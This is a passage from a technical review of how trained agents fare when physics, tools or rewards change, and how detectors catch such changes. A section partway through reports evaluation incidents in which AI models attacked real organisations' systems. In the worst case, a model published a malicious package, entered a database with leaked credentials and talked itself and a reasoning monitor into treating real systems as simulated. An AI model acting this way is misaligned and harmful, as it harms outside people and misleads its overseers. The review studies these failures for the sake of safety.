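The distance shrinks as long as the number in brackets is between −1 and 1, which requires k to be between about 0.14 and 3. The last column of the table gives the variance of x when random pushes also act on the machine, as a multiple of the variance of the pushes.

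| Actuator strength k | Distance left after one step | Variance under random pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −100% | grows without limit |
| 2 | −30% | 1.1 times |
| 1 (normal) | 40% | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 75% | 2.3 times |
| 0.2 | 96% | 13 times |
| 0.15 | 99.5% | 100 times |
| 0 (dead) | 110% | grows without limit |
| −1 (reversed) | 180% | grows without limit |

A minus sign means the machine overshoots the target. Halving the actuator's strength roughly doubles the variance, while a drop from 20 to 15 per cent of normal strength multiplies it by eight. Doubling the strength helps a little. A reversed actuator, such as a motor with swapped wires, is far worse than a dead one, because the policy then pushes the machine away from the target, and harder the further away it gets.

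Changes in the physics have similar effects. A cart that is twice as heavy accelerates half as much under the same force, so extra mass acts much like a weaker actuator. If the drift becomes stronger, the policy keeps control until the drift reaches 70 per cent per step. Under a steady outside push b, such as wind, the cart settles where x = 0.4x + b, which is 1.67b from the target. A motor that adds a constant offset to every command has the same effect. A policy with memory can remove this error by pushing harder for as long as the error lasts, provided it can rely on its sensor to be accurate.

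### Where correction fails

Real actuators have a maximum force. If the machine's control input cannot exceed 1 in either direction, the drift equals the strongest possible correction at a distance of 10, and the machine cannot return from beyond that point. Halving the actuator's strength reduces this distance to 5.

Because the correction is limited, a small increase in the push can also cause a sudden loss of control. The error grows in proportion to a steady push until the correction reaches its maximum. Under a push of 0.85, the machine settles 1.42 from its target, but under 0.87 it never settles, because even the maximum correction is slightly too weak. If two machines start on target under these pushes, the difference is hard to see after 15 steps, when they are 1.42 and 1.65 away, but after 50 steps they are 1.42 and 11.2 away.

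A temporary fault does lasting harm only if the machine passes a point from which it cannot recover before the fault ends. Ten steps with a dead actuator multiply the distance by 2.6. If the machine starts at a distance of 0.5, it reaches 1.3, and one working step brings it back to about 0.5. If it starts at 4, it passes 10 and cannot recover. A walking robot that cannot get up passes such a point when it falls over, and a gripper may pass one when it drops a glass.

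### Tests with altered mass, friction and gravity

Experiments with neural-network policies show the same benefit from correction. *APEX* (2026) describes a simulated arm that inserts a peg into a hole. The arm's joint controllers receive either a recorded movement unchanged or the same movement with APEX's corrections. As the researchers raised the friction in the joints from zero, the success rate of the unchanged recording fell from 20 to 7 per cent, while that of the corrected version went from about 80 to about 87 per cent. The gap is large partly because the researchers had set the joint controllers too soft to replay the recording reliably.

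*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) reports tests on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, in which mass, inertia, friction and motor torque were varied one at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal. The training range was defined as 0.8 to 1.2. The return of an ordinary PPO policy collapsed outside that range. Varying the physics during training slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Raising friction above normal, however, made no difference, presumably because a foot that already grips cannot slip any less.

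The same researchers also tested a simulated drone that carries a load on a cable. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kilograms and the cable was up to half a metre long. In the altered test, the load weighed 0.5 kilograms, the cable was one metre long, and the random outside forces had twice the range used in training.

| Training method | Error, normal range | Error, altered test | Crashes, altered test |
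|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with varied physics | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

EPOpt trains on the runs that go worst, RARL trains against an opponent that pushes the drone, and RAPO is the researchers' own method. The errors cover only flights that did not crash, so they understate the harm to PPO, which crashed on two flights in five.

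No method in these studies removes the threshold altogether. The method in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) matched or beat its competitors under most changes to two simulated pole-balancing tasks. But when the cart in one task became much heavier, this method also performed worse, and most of the others came close to failure. A heavier cart responds more slowly to a push, so the pole can tip too far to recover.

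Chen and colleagues tested 20 kinds of policy without further training under 220 changes, mostly to gravity, body shape, friction and actuator strength. They sorted the changes into four levels, which for the walking and hopping robots ranged from 10 to 40 per cent above or below normal. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, policies trained for robustness scored 10.3 points higher than ordinary ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points higher at the strongest. Both groups did worse as the changes grew. The weakest actuators tested kept 5 per cent of their strength, so the results do not cover actuators that fail completely.

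Chen and colleagues also combined several kinds of change in two tasks, and in both, altered physics did more damage than noise, delay or a moved goal. This is unsurprising in the task where an arm pushes objects, because they let the mass of the arm's parts vary from 0.03 to 32 times normal and the damping of its joints rise to 1,800 times normal. The ranges for the hopping robot were much closer to ordinary wear, with actuators between 0.84 and 1.14 times normal strength, although the robot also received occasional shoves.

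Altered gravity mattered far less to a robot arm, which does not need to balance, than to a hopping robot. π0.5, a successor to the vision-language-action model π0, kept 95 per cent of its normal performance at inserting a battery into a computer mouse under the strongest change in gravity, but only 33 per cent when the camera image was badly blurred.

A high success rate can also hide strain on the machine that later leads to repairs. In another test by Chen and colleagues, an arm had to open a drawer under fourteen conditions outside its training range. Two policies succeeded in nearly every trial. In 84 per cent of trials, one policy stayed within a set budget for driving the arm's joints towards their limits, while the other exceeded the budget every time.

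More correction does not always help. You et al., whose method rewards regular movement, scaled the body masses of simulated robots to between 0.25 and 1.75 times normal. Policies trained with the method tend to repeat a steady gait and react less to small variations, and they scored higher than the alternatives when the change in mass was small. A stable gait can tolerate a slightly heavier leg without responding to it.

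### When the physics keeps shifting

Gu and colleagues tested OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing dynamics, under physics that changed continually. In one test, gravity on a simulated four-legged robot swung between normal and twice normal, while the wind varied by 20 per cent around its average. In another, the lengths of a hopping robot's torso and foot kept changing. OMPO performed significantly worse under these shifts than in a constant environment. Gravity and wind rose and fell together, so the first test cannot separate their effects.

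The agent was learning throughout, so the result is hard to apply to a frozen policy. A learner has to combine experience collected under weak and strong gravity, and some of it is always out of date. A frozen policy without memory doesn't have this problem. Its performance depends on the current gravity and the position in which the earlier gravity left it.

### Planning for the worst physics

A robust Markov decision process makes uncertainty about the physics part of the planning problem. The designer specifies a set 𝒫 of possible dynamics instead of a single rule P, and training looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst member of the set:

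max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P) ]

Here π is the policy and J is its expected return. If the worst dynamics may be different for every state and action, the value of a state follows from the values of the states after it, as in ordinary planning:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ · min over P in 𝒫 of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route, which earns 10 points or nothing if it falls, or a long route that always earns 8. In training it fell on 5 per cent of short trips, so the short route earned 9.5 points on average. If the designer allows for a floor on which the robot falls 30 per cent of the time, the short route averages only 7 points in the worst case, and the robust policy takes the long one. The long route earns 1.5 points less per trip than the short route on a normal floor and 1 point more on a slippery one. The robust policy therefore earns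 more on average only if the floor is slippery on more than 60 per cent of trips. That threshold would be lower if a fall also destroyed the robot.

In the example machine, a more cautious rule responds more weakly. At normal actuator strength, the best rule is u = −1.1x, which reaches the target in one step but loses control if the actuator becomes more than 1.9 times as strong. For strengths anywhere from half to three times normal, the rule with the best worst case is u = −0.63x. It never loses control in that range, but at normal strength each step leaves 47 per cent of the remaining distance.

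Planning for the worst dynamics separately at each step can make a policy more cautious than the real danger justifies. For example, a robot might plan for a floor that turns slippery wherever it is about to step. A floor that is wet for the whole run is a weaker threat because it doesn't change from step to step.

The size of the set also matters, and RAPO, the method with no crashes in the drone test, limits it by KL divergence. The set contains all dynamics whose divergence from the normal ones is at most ε, and the worst expected value within it is

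max over η > 0 of [ −(1/η) ln E(e^(−ηV)) − ε/η ]

The exponential gives bad outcomes extra weight, and η controls how much. For the delivery robot, a budget of ε = 0.14 raises the assumed chance of a fall from 5 to 20 per cent and lowers the value of the short route to 8, equal to that of the long route. With any larger budget, the robot chooses the long route.

The same quantity determines how quickly a detector can notice a change. With one false alarm per 10,000 trips, an ideal detector would need about 66 trips to detect a rise in the chance of a fall from 5 to 20 per cent. A robust policy planned with this budget is therefore prepared for changes that take at least that long to detect, and monitoring would catch larger changes sooner.

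RAPO trains in several simulators with different physics, giving more weight to those in which the policy currently does badly. A second network makes the outcome of individual steps worse within the KL limit. In the drone test under normal conditions, RAPO's error was 7.6 centimetres, almost the same as PPO's 7.5, while EPOpt's was 9.1. RAPO needs more computation per training step, and the set of changes it trains against still has to include the one the agent eventually meets.

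### When an action is no longer available

A change that affects only one action does no harm until the agent needs that action. A delivery robot with a broken emergency brake may work normally for months with no sign of the fault in its log. When it does need to brake, the harm depends on what it does instead.

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, tested removing many actions at once. Their benchmark simulates the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using the records of about 17,000 hospital patients. It is meant for testing algorithms, not for guiding treatment. The simulation has 716 patient states and 25 actions, each combining a dose of intravenous fluid with a dose of drugs that raise blood pressure. The return is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise.

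In each state, the benchmark allows only treatments that doctors gave there more than 20 times. A policy that picks among these at random keeps 78 per cent of simulated patients alive, as does an estimate of the doctors' policy. The best possible policy keeps 88 per cent alive. Choudhary and colleagues then removed each treatment with a fixed probability, always leaving at least one per state. If a policy chose a removed treatment, the simulator gave one of the remaining treatments at random.

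The best policy can lose only about 10 percentage points on average in this test, because even random choices among common treatments do fairly well. Once every removable treatment is gone, each state has one option left and all policies behave identically. The result would be very different if removed treatments were replaced by no treatment.

A second version of the benchmark allowed treatments that appeared as few as six times in the records. The best policy's survival rate rose to 96 per cent, which Choudhary and colleagues consider unrealistic. They suspect that the policy exploited rare treatments that had happened to turn out well. When they removed treatments at random from this version, the results varied more between removals, as would be expected if the policy depended heavily on a few actions.

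### When a language-model agent's tools change

A language-model agent carries out a task by calling software tools, such as a calendar or a payment service, and using what they return to decide what to do next. These tool calls are its actions. The model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so the agent is a frozen policy with a memory. Its tools, however, change often. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) cites the payments company Stripe, which renamed a settlement-timing parameter and replaced its methods for previewing invoices.

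A program that still uses the old name usually gets an error message, which gives a language model much more information than a stalled motor gives a robot. Other faults produce no message. *RITE* (2026) defines a silent tool error as a correctly formed result with the wrong content, such as an outdated price or the record of a customer with a similar name.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared both kinds of failure. Six models worked on 24 simulated tasks, including travel booking and file management, with one fault in each run. A tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if it had been renamed, or returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60 per cent.

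| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 63% | |
| Timeout | 92% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Plausible wrong value | 59% | 60% | 0.6 |

The models' choices are partly random, so even two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63 per cent of the time. Against that baseline, only a missing tool clearly reduced the agents' success. The agents noticed a missing tool as often as they noticed a timeout, but retrying could not restore the tool.

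For the third column, Kraishan compared the final state of the files, bookings and accounts. The wrong values look harmless there because they changed only what the agent read, which makes them an observation fault among the five channels. An agent that tells its user the wrong fuel level has failed the user, but the simulated car is still in the correct state. ToolMaze, an earlier benchmark that Kraishan describes, found that recovery fell most when errors were silent. Its tasks offer alternative tools, which makes it easier to work around a tool that is openly missing.

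Models that reason at length before acting noticed 9 percentage points fewer of the faults than ordinary models from the same families and changed their next action 10 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery. Telling two of the models to check every result had no measurable effect. The models tested, which include DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, date from 2025 or slightly earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones.

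Errors that come with a message seem easier to fix through training. Kraishan cites PALADIN, a method that trains agents on failed tool calls and raised their recovery rate from 24 to 90 per cent. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) found that, for agents that query databases, the raw error message worked about as well as a more carefully explained one. Recovery depended on noticing the failure and trying again. The same paper reports that, in the benchmark AgentChaos, simulated faults in the connection to the language model itself reduced success on the first attempt by up to 50 percentage points.

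A small edit to a tool's description can do more harm than removing the tool. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), replacing a description caused the largest drop in success for the model Hunyuan-3-High, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered success by only about five percentage points. These figures are rough because the analysis covers 67 edits to 25 tasks. One plausible reason for the order is that a misleading description can make the agent misuse a working tool. Descriptions can also be wrong by accident. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) found descriptions in an existing benchmark that left out required parameters or listed unsupported ones, so calls failed even when the agent had picked the right tool.

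The harm from renaming a tool depends on whether the agent keeps the records of its past use. *TabAgent* (2026) tests a small program that selects the tools an agent is likely to need, partly from such records. About 79 per cent of its top choices were tools the task required. Renaming the tools made almost no difference if their records moved to the new names. If the records were lost, the figure fell to 55 per cent with meaningless new names and to 36 per cent with synonyms. Deleting half of the tools that a task did not need raised the figure from about 79 to 85 per cent, because fewer wrong choices remained.

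Some tasks become impossible after a change. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) describes a benchmark, Bench2Robust, that includes episodes where this happens. The harm in these episodes is total, but the regret is zero because no agent could have completed the task. An agent is most useful here if it stops and reports the fault before it makes a payment or deletes a file that nobody can restore.

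## Does a change in reward matter once learning has stopped?

The results of an agent's work can lose value even when its sensors and motors work as they did in training. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned a fast gait, and then the price of electricity triples. Nothing the robot observes has changed and its policy no longer changes, so it keeps walking the same way and its owner pays the higher bill.

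### Why the behaviour stays the same

Wibowo and colleagues describe one step as a product of five factors, and reward appears only in the last. That factor sums to 1 over all possible rewards under any reward rule, so a new rule leaves the distribution of states, observations and actions unchanged. The same argument applies to every later step in the episode. The KL divergence between logs of observations and actions before and after the change is therefore exactly zero, and no detector that reads only those logs can find the change.

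Because the agent follows the same paths as before, the harm is the average difference between the old rewards r and the new rewards r̂ along them:

harm = E[ Σ γᵗ (rₜ − r̂ₜ) ]

This is only the reward part of the simulation lemma, because the other part, which covers the loss from landing in worse states, is zero. An owner can calculate the harm from old logs without running the robot again, provided the logs contain whatever the new reward depends on.

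Suppose the robot earns 1 point per metre and loses points for the energy it uses. In a minute, the fast gait covers 100 metres and uses 40 units of energy, while a slower gait covers 80 metres and uses 15.

| Price per unit of energy | Fast gait | Slow gait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 57.5 |

The frozen policy keeps the fast gait and loses 40 points per minute. If these are the only two gaits, a retrained robot would lose 22.5 points per minute, so the regret is 17.5 points per minute. If every reward were halved instead, the return would halve, but retraining would not help because the fast gait would still be better. If every reward changed sign, the policy that was best before the change would become the worst.

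All this assumes that the policy doesn't receive the reward as an input. Wibowo and colleagues mention RL², an agent that adapts to a new task by using its recent history while its network parameters stay fixed. That history includes rewards, so a new reward rule can change how RL² acts.

### Two meanings of "problem"

Schott and colleagues leave reward changes out of their survey of robustness. They argue that changing the reward function after deployment poses no robustness problem, because the function is used only during training. This is right if the question is whether the change can disturb the policy. If a frozen policy never reads the reward signal, an attacker who falsifies the signal can't change what the policy does, and robust training has no disturbance to counter.

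The owner, however, needs to know whether the policy's results are still worth having. The framework of Gu and colleagues distinguishes the reward the agent receives, which can contain errors, from the environment's true reward, which determines the return and may also change. Once a policy is frozen, errors in the received reward do not affect its return, but a change in the true reward can sharply reduce it even if the policy's actions stay the same.

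Training can prepare a policy for new values only if its observations reveal them. A robot that receives the current electricity price could learn to switch gaits. Without that input, it has to use the same gait at every price.

### Real systems behind a simulated exercise

In some recent incidents, the stakes changed and the agents had evidence of it. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published an assessment of four incidents in its cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of data. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The models then broke into real organisations' systems.

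Commands that harm nobody when run against a simulated company can expose or destroy people's data when run against a real one. The tests did not isolate a change in reward, because the real internet also looks and responds differently from a small simulated network. Unlike the robot with the higher electricity bill, the models therefore had a chance to detect the change.

Anthropic first described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It regarded them mainly as operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they took them for part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong. The explanation had relied on the models' written reasoning, which further tests suggested was biased towards carrying on.

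In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a company's database. Anthropic later showed the outputs from this run one at a time to separate copies of the model, which classified 79 per cent of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72 per cent and did not address whether it was real in the rest.

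Part of that gap is reasonable, because the separate copies had not read the statement that there was no internet access. But that statement should count for less as contrary evidence accumulates. Suppose it makes a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each realistic output is twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. Ten independent outputs would then make the two about equally likely, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The run lasted almost 1,900 actions. Its outputs were not independent, because a very elaborate simulation would look realistic in many ways at once, but the model never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation.

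Getting the model to say that the systems might be real did not reliably change its behaviour. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that they might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of reruns, as before. When a line in the output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, although it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22 per cent of reruns.

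A small chance of real harm can be enough to make stopping the right choice. Suppose that finishing the exercise is worth 1 and attacking a real system costs 99. If p is the chance that the target is real, going ahead pays on average only when

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 99

which requires p to be below 1 per cent. In one follow-up exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance at 5 per cent. Asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent at most. Across all the cases where it had admitted some possibility of harm and faced this question, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7 per cent of the time.

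The other models treated the evidence differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because its name matched the fictional target's. The model went ahead much less often in reruns that added clues that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of reruns from that point.

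Reminders also became less effective as the model kept working. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90 per cent of reruns. If three more turns of its own activity followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40 per cent. A single warning at the start may do little for an agent that works for many hours. The research model did better when its instructions allowed it to end a broken exercise without penalty. It then abandoned the task in every rerun within four turns of finding its original target offline.

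In a simulated reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

Correcting the configuration error would not remove the risk in tests that need internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a separate evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately enabled internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

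### Noise in the training reward

Reward has its full effect during training, but random errors in it can be surprisingly harmless. Gu and colleagues trained PPO policies on HalfCheetah with random noise added to every reward, then tested them without it:

| Noise in the training reward | Return in the test | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,751 | |
| 0.10 | 6,812 | +18% |
| 0.15 | 6,351 | +10% |

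The noise averaged zero, so it didn't change any policy's expected return or which policy was best. It also added up to little over an episode of 1,000 steps, typically only about 3 points from independent errors of 0.10, because positive and negative errors mostly cancel.

The gains are harder to explain. Schott and colleagues list noisy training rewards as one way to stop a policy from fitting its training conditions too closely. But the noise here was less than 3 per cent of the average reward per step, and separate training runs of the same algorithm often end with quite different scores. The experiment shows no harm from the noise, but it is weak evidence of a benefit. It also compares policies that learned under different rewards, as Wibowo and colleagues point out, so its results can't be compared with the losses that a finished policy suffers from noisy sensors or commands.

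Random errors in reward average out over many trials, but systematic errors do not. Suppose action A is worth 1.0 and action B 0.9, and each recorded reward has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 trials of each, the agent ranks B above A about one time in four. After 10,000 trials of each, it almost never does. If the reward program also adds 0.2 to B's reward every time, the agent's estimate for B settles at 1.1, and more data only make the wrong choice more certain.

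Even a reward error that is the same on every step can be harmful if the agent influences how long an episode lasts. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching an exit, which ends the episode, and a fault adds 0.15 points to every step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, wandering forever earns 0.15/(1 − 0.99) = 15 points, so the robot learns to avoid the exit. In episodes of fixed length, the same fault would add the same amount to every policy's score, so the best policy would not change.

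Random noise can also do systematic damage if the learning algorithm does more than average it. An algorithm that takes the highest of several noisy estimates will tend to pick one that is too high. Noise can also cause errors in an algorithm that changes its behavior at a threshold. Gu and colleagues added noise to the safety costs observed by two algorithms that train a simulated walker under safety limits. One of them, CRPO, switches from pursuing reward to reducing cost when its cost estimate exceeds a limit, so noise near the limit can trigger the wrong switch. CRPO's performance fell quickly, while the other algorithm, PCRPO, did better with noise than without. When two agents jointly controlled one HalfCheetah, disruptions that included reward noise also made learning worse.

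Once training stops, the policy keeps whatever it learned from a faulty reward, and correcting the reward afterwards has no effect. This makes the cause of unwanted behaviour hard to trace. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident but identified no single cause. It found examples of such reasoning in training runs, but these did not become more common as training progressed, which suggests that the rewards were not directly encouraging it.

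### When the agent keeps learning

A reward fault that a frozen policy would ignore can gradually change an agent that is still learning. Suppose such an agent estimates the value Q of each action and moves the estimate 1 per cent of the way towards every new reward:

Q ← Q + 0.01 (r − Q)

The agent starts with correct estimates of 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B, so it chooses A. A fault then makes the program record only 0.5 for A. After 22 uses of A, the estimate is still just above 0.9, and the agent still chooses A. After the 23rd, the estimate falls below 0.9 and the agent switches to B.

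The harm can continue after the fault is fixed. Even if engineers repair the reward program right after the switch, an agent that always picks the action with the higher estimate never tries A again, so its low estimate of A is never corrected. If it instead tries A once every 100 steps, it needs four trials, or about 400 steps, to return to A. A higher learning rate would shorten the recovery but also let a briefer fault cause the switch.

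Few experiments change only the reward while an agent keeps learning. In the grid world of Wibowo and colleagues, new reward values lowered the success rates of all three learners. DQN's rate declined gradually and then partly recovered, whereas a shifted view caused a sharp drop. We would expect this gradual decline if the agent has to relearn its policy before its behaviour changes.

The agents may have adapted well despite their lower success rate, because success meant reaching the target, and the new rewards made the target worth less. With a penalty of 0.1 points per move, an agent that takes 20 moves to reach the target loses 2 points and gains only 1. If standing still carried no penalty, an agent that stopped pursuing distant targets would have adapted correctly to the new rewards, even though it reached the target less often.

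An attacker can also corrupt the reward on purpose. Schott and colleagues cite energy pricing as a setting where this could happen.

### Watching the reward itself

If a change affects only the reward, a monitor has to read the reward to detect it. Greenberg and Mannor tested this with trained agents in three simulated tasks: keeping a pendulum upright, running as HalfCheetah and walking as a humanoid. In some experiments they raised only the control cost, a penalty for effort. The agents acted as before but received less reward. Their own tests detected every such increase, usually within a few episodes. A plain test of the average reward missed the change in the pendulum task even when they tripled the penalty.

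The plain test failed because some time steps are far noisier than others. In the pendulum task, the variance of the reward at one step can be 100,000 times that at another. Suppose an episode has two independent steps whose rewards normally vary by 10 and 0.1, and a change lowers both by 0.5. The total falls by 1, which is too small to notice against its normal variation of about 10. But the second reward falls by five times its normal variation, so a test that gives noisier steps less weight, as Greenberg and Mannor's does, can easily detect the change.

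To limit false alarms, they built artificial histories by drawing whole episodes at random from the normal records, ran the test on them and set the threshold so that 5 per cent raised an alarm. Each history covered 30 or 50 episodes, so there was roughly one false alarm per 600 to 1,000 episodes. They also checked two recent periods at once. For HalfCheetah, a 30 per cent increase in the control cost showed up quickly in the last 5 episodes, while a 10 per cent increase showed up only over the last 50.

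An alarm from this test does not always mean the agent is doing worse overall. With a shorter pendulum, the average reward rose, but the test raised an alarm because rewards fell at some of the steady steps. With a longer pendulum, rewards rose slightly at the steady steps but fell at others, and the weighted test could miss the loss. A combination of three tests, including the plain average, worked for every change tested.

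Outside a simulator, the recorded reward may be wrong, as when the delivery robot counted wheel turns on a slippery floor. If the walking robot's software still calculates energy costs at the old electricity price, the logged rewards will look normal until someone updates the formula or checks the bill.

Other outcomes arrive late or not at all. If a robot makes 100 deliveries a day and complaints take 30 days to arrive, it completes 3,000 deliveries before the monitor receives any evidence of a problem. If staff check only a random 5 per cent of deliveries, any detector needs about 20 times as many deliveries to collect the same evidence. For a loss of 20 per cent of the range of returns, this raises the earlier limit for an ideal detector from 115 episodes to 2,300.

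The cybersecurity incidents show how long damage can go undiscovered when it isn't recorded. In the exercises, success meant finding the hidden data, whether or not outsiders were harmed. One of the four incidents took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely in a second scan, and found no further cases as severe.

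Reading the agent's account of the stakes was not always enough either. When Anthropic tested monitors that read the models' reasoning after a run, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's arguments that the environment was simulated. Checking the network connection before the exercise began would not have depended on those arguments or on any record of the damage.

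## Which changes do detectors catch, and which do they miss?

Most programs that monitor a trained agent read its observations and commands but not its rewards. They can raise an alarm before a fault lowers the agent's score, but they miss any change that affects only the reward. When Mittag and colleagues let only the reward drift, their detectors' scores stayed exactly the same.

Detectors differ mainly in what they compare with the training data: single states, stretches of recent data, or the step from one state to the next. This choice largely determines which changes they can find.

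### What a detector compares

The simplest detectors score each state separately. One common score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a state is from the training average, adjusted for how much each quantity normally varies and which quantities vary together. Suppose two joints of a walking robot nearly always bend together, with a correlation of 0.95. If both angles are one standard deviation above average, the squared distance is about 1. If one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, the squared distance is 40, although each angle is ordinary by itself. Other detectors count how few training states lie near the new one, or train a network to compress and rebuild normal states and measure how badly it rebuilds the new one. All of these detectors miss an ordinary state that occurs at the wrong moment.

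A window detector summarises the last few steps, for example by their average, their spread and the size of the jumps between them, and compares the summary with summaries from training. It can detect a sensor that jumps back and forth between ordinary values, but it misses a change if the window contains too few abnormal steps to look unusual.

A transition detector learns to predict the next state from the current state and the command. In PEDM (Haider et al., 2023), several neural networks each sample several predictions of the next state, and the anomaly score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the nearest prediction. A step therefore scores high only if every prediction was far off. This works well for a robot on a wet floor, where its postures may all be familiar but no longer follow from its commands. Ensemble disagreement also trains several predictors, but it measures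 how much their predictions differ. It doesn't compare them with the actual next state, so it detects unfamiliar situations better than altered physics.

Some agents already learn a world model that turns each camera image into a short description and predicts the next description. This avoids the difficulty of predicting every pixel. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) use the mismatch between the predicted and observed descriptions as an anomaly score, so the agent's own model can detect changes in both appearance and physics. A mismatch doesn't show whether the change matters to the task.

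### Nine changes to a lunar lander

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft fires its engines to land softly. The same frozen policy controlled the spacecraft in every run. The detectors learned from 30 normal runs and then scored 20 runs for each of nine changes. Runs lasted up to 500 steps, and the change began at step 166.

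The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen abnormal step a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For each change, the table shows the detector with the highest AUROC and how long it took, on average, to raise an alarm.

| Change | Best detector | AUROC | Alarm delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some sensors' readings shuffled in time | window | 0.999 | 0 |
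| Sensor noise | window | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sensor dropout | window | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| All readings shifted and more spread out | single-state | 0.997 | 0 |
| Every movement enlarged | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Stuck actuator | single-state | 0.919 | 45 |
| Movements enlarged gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Late readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

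A delay of 334 steps means that the run ended without an alarm, so PEDM never raised one for the last change.

A single-state detector was best at finding a stuck actuator. The log contained only the policy's commands, so no detector could compare them with what the engines did. But an engine that keeps repeating one action soon carries the craft into positions it never occupied in training. The detector responded to those positions, so its alarm does not identify the actuator as the cause.

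These scores also depend on the strength of the change. In the table's tests, every movement was 2.2 times its normal size, and PEDM's AUROC was 0.927. It fell to 0.826 when movements were 1.6 times normal, and to 0.608 when they were 1.15 times normal. At 1.15 times, a threshold low enough to catch 95 per cent of the abnormal steps would also have flagged 70 per cent of the normal ones.

### Good scores and late alarms

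PEDM scored most abnormal steps higher than normal ones, but it raised alarms late because most of those scores were still below its threshold, which was the highest score in a separate set of normal data. The window detector detected enlarged movements much faster, with an average delay of 27 steps and an AUROC of 0.899.

A quick alarm can also be a false one that happens to come after the change. For late readings, the window detector had the shortest average delay, 73 steps, but its AUROC was only 0.533. For the change tied to the main engine, a CUSUM detector was quickest, with a delay of 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, which is worse than guessing. Many of these alarms were probably false.

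Detection delays are therefore hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. In a later study of fifteen detectors, Mittag and colleagues set nearly every threshold so that about 5 per cent of normal steps exceeded it. PEDM's average delay was then 12.5 steps, and the shortest average delay of any detector was 11.1. But a program that raised alarms at random on 5 per cent of steps would raise its first after about 19 steps on average. At that setting, a normal run of 500 steps would contain about 25 false alarms.

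In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) set the threshold by conformal prediction. They score a set of normal transitions, sort the scores and choose a threshold that gives the desired confidence. Calibration on normal data can only limit false alarms, although they describe the result as a guaranteed rate of detection. How often the detector catches a change depends on how far that change moves the scores, which nobody can know from normal data alone. Even the limit on false alarms assumes that new normal data resemble the calibration data. A low rate of false alarms per step can still be a nuisance. If 1 per cent of normal steps exceeded the threshold, a robot that acts 20 times per second would raise a false alarm every five seconds on average.

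### Separating a fault from the passage of time

Anomaly scores can rise during a run even if nothing is wrong. A lander near the ground moves differently from one high above it, and contact with the ground is hard to predict. If an experimenter starts a fault at step 166 and compares the scores before and after, a detector can do well just by giving later steps higher scores.

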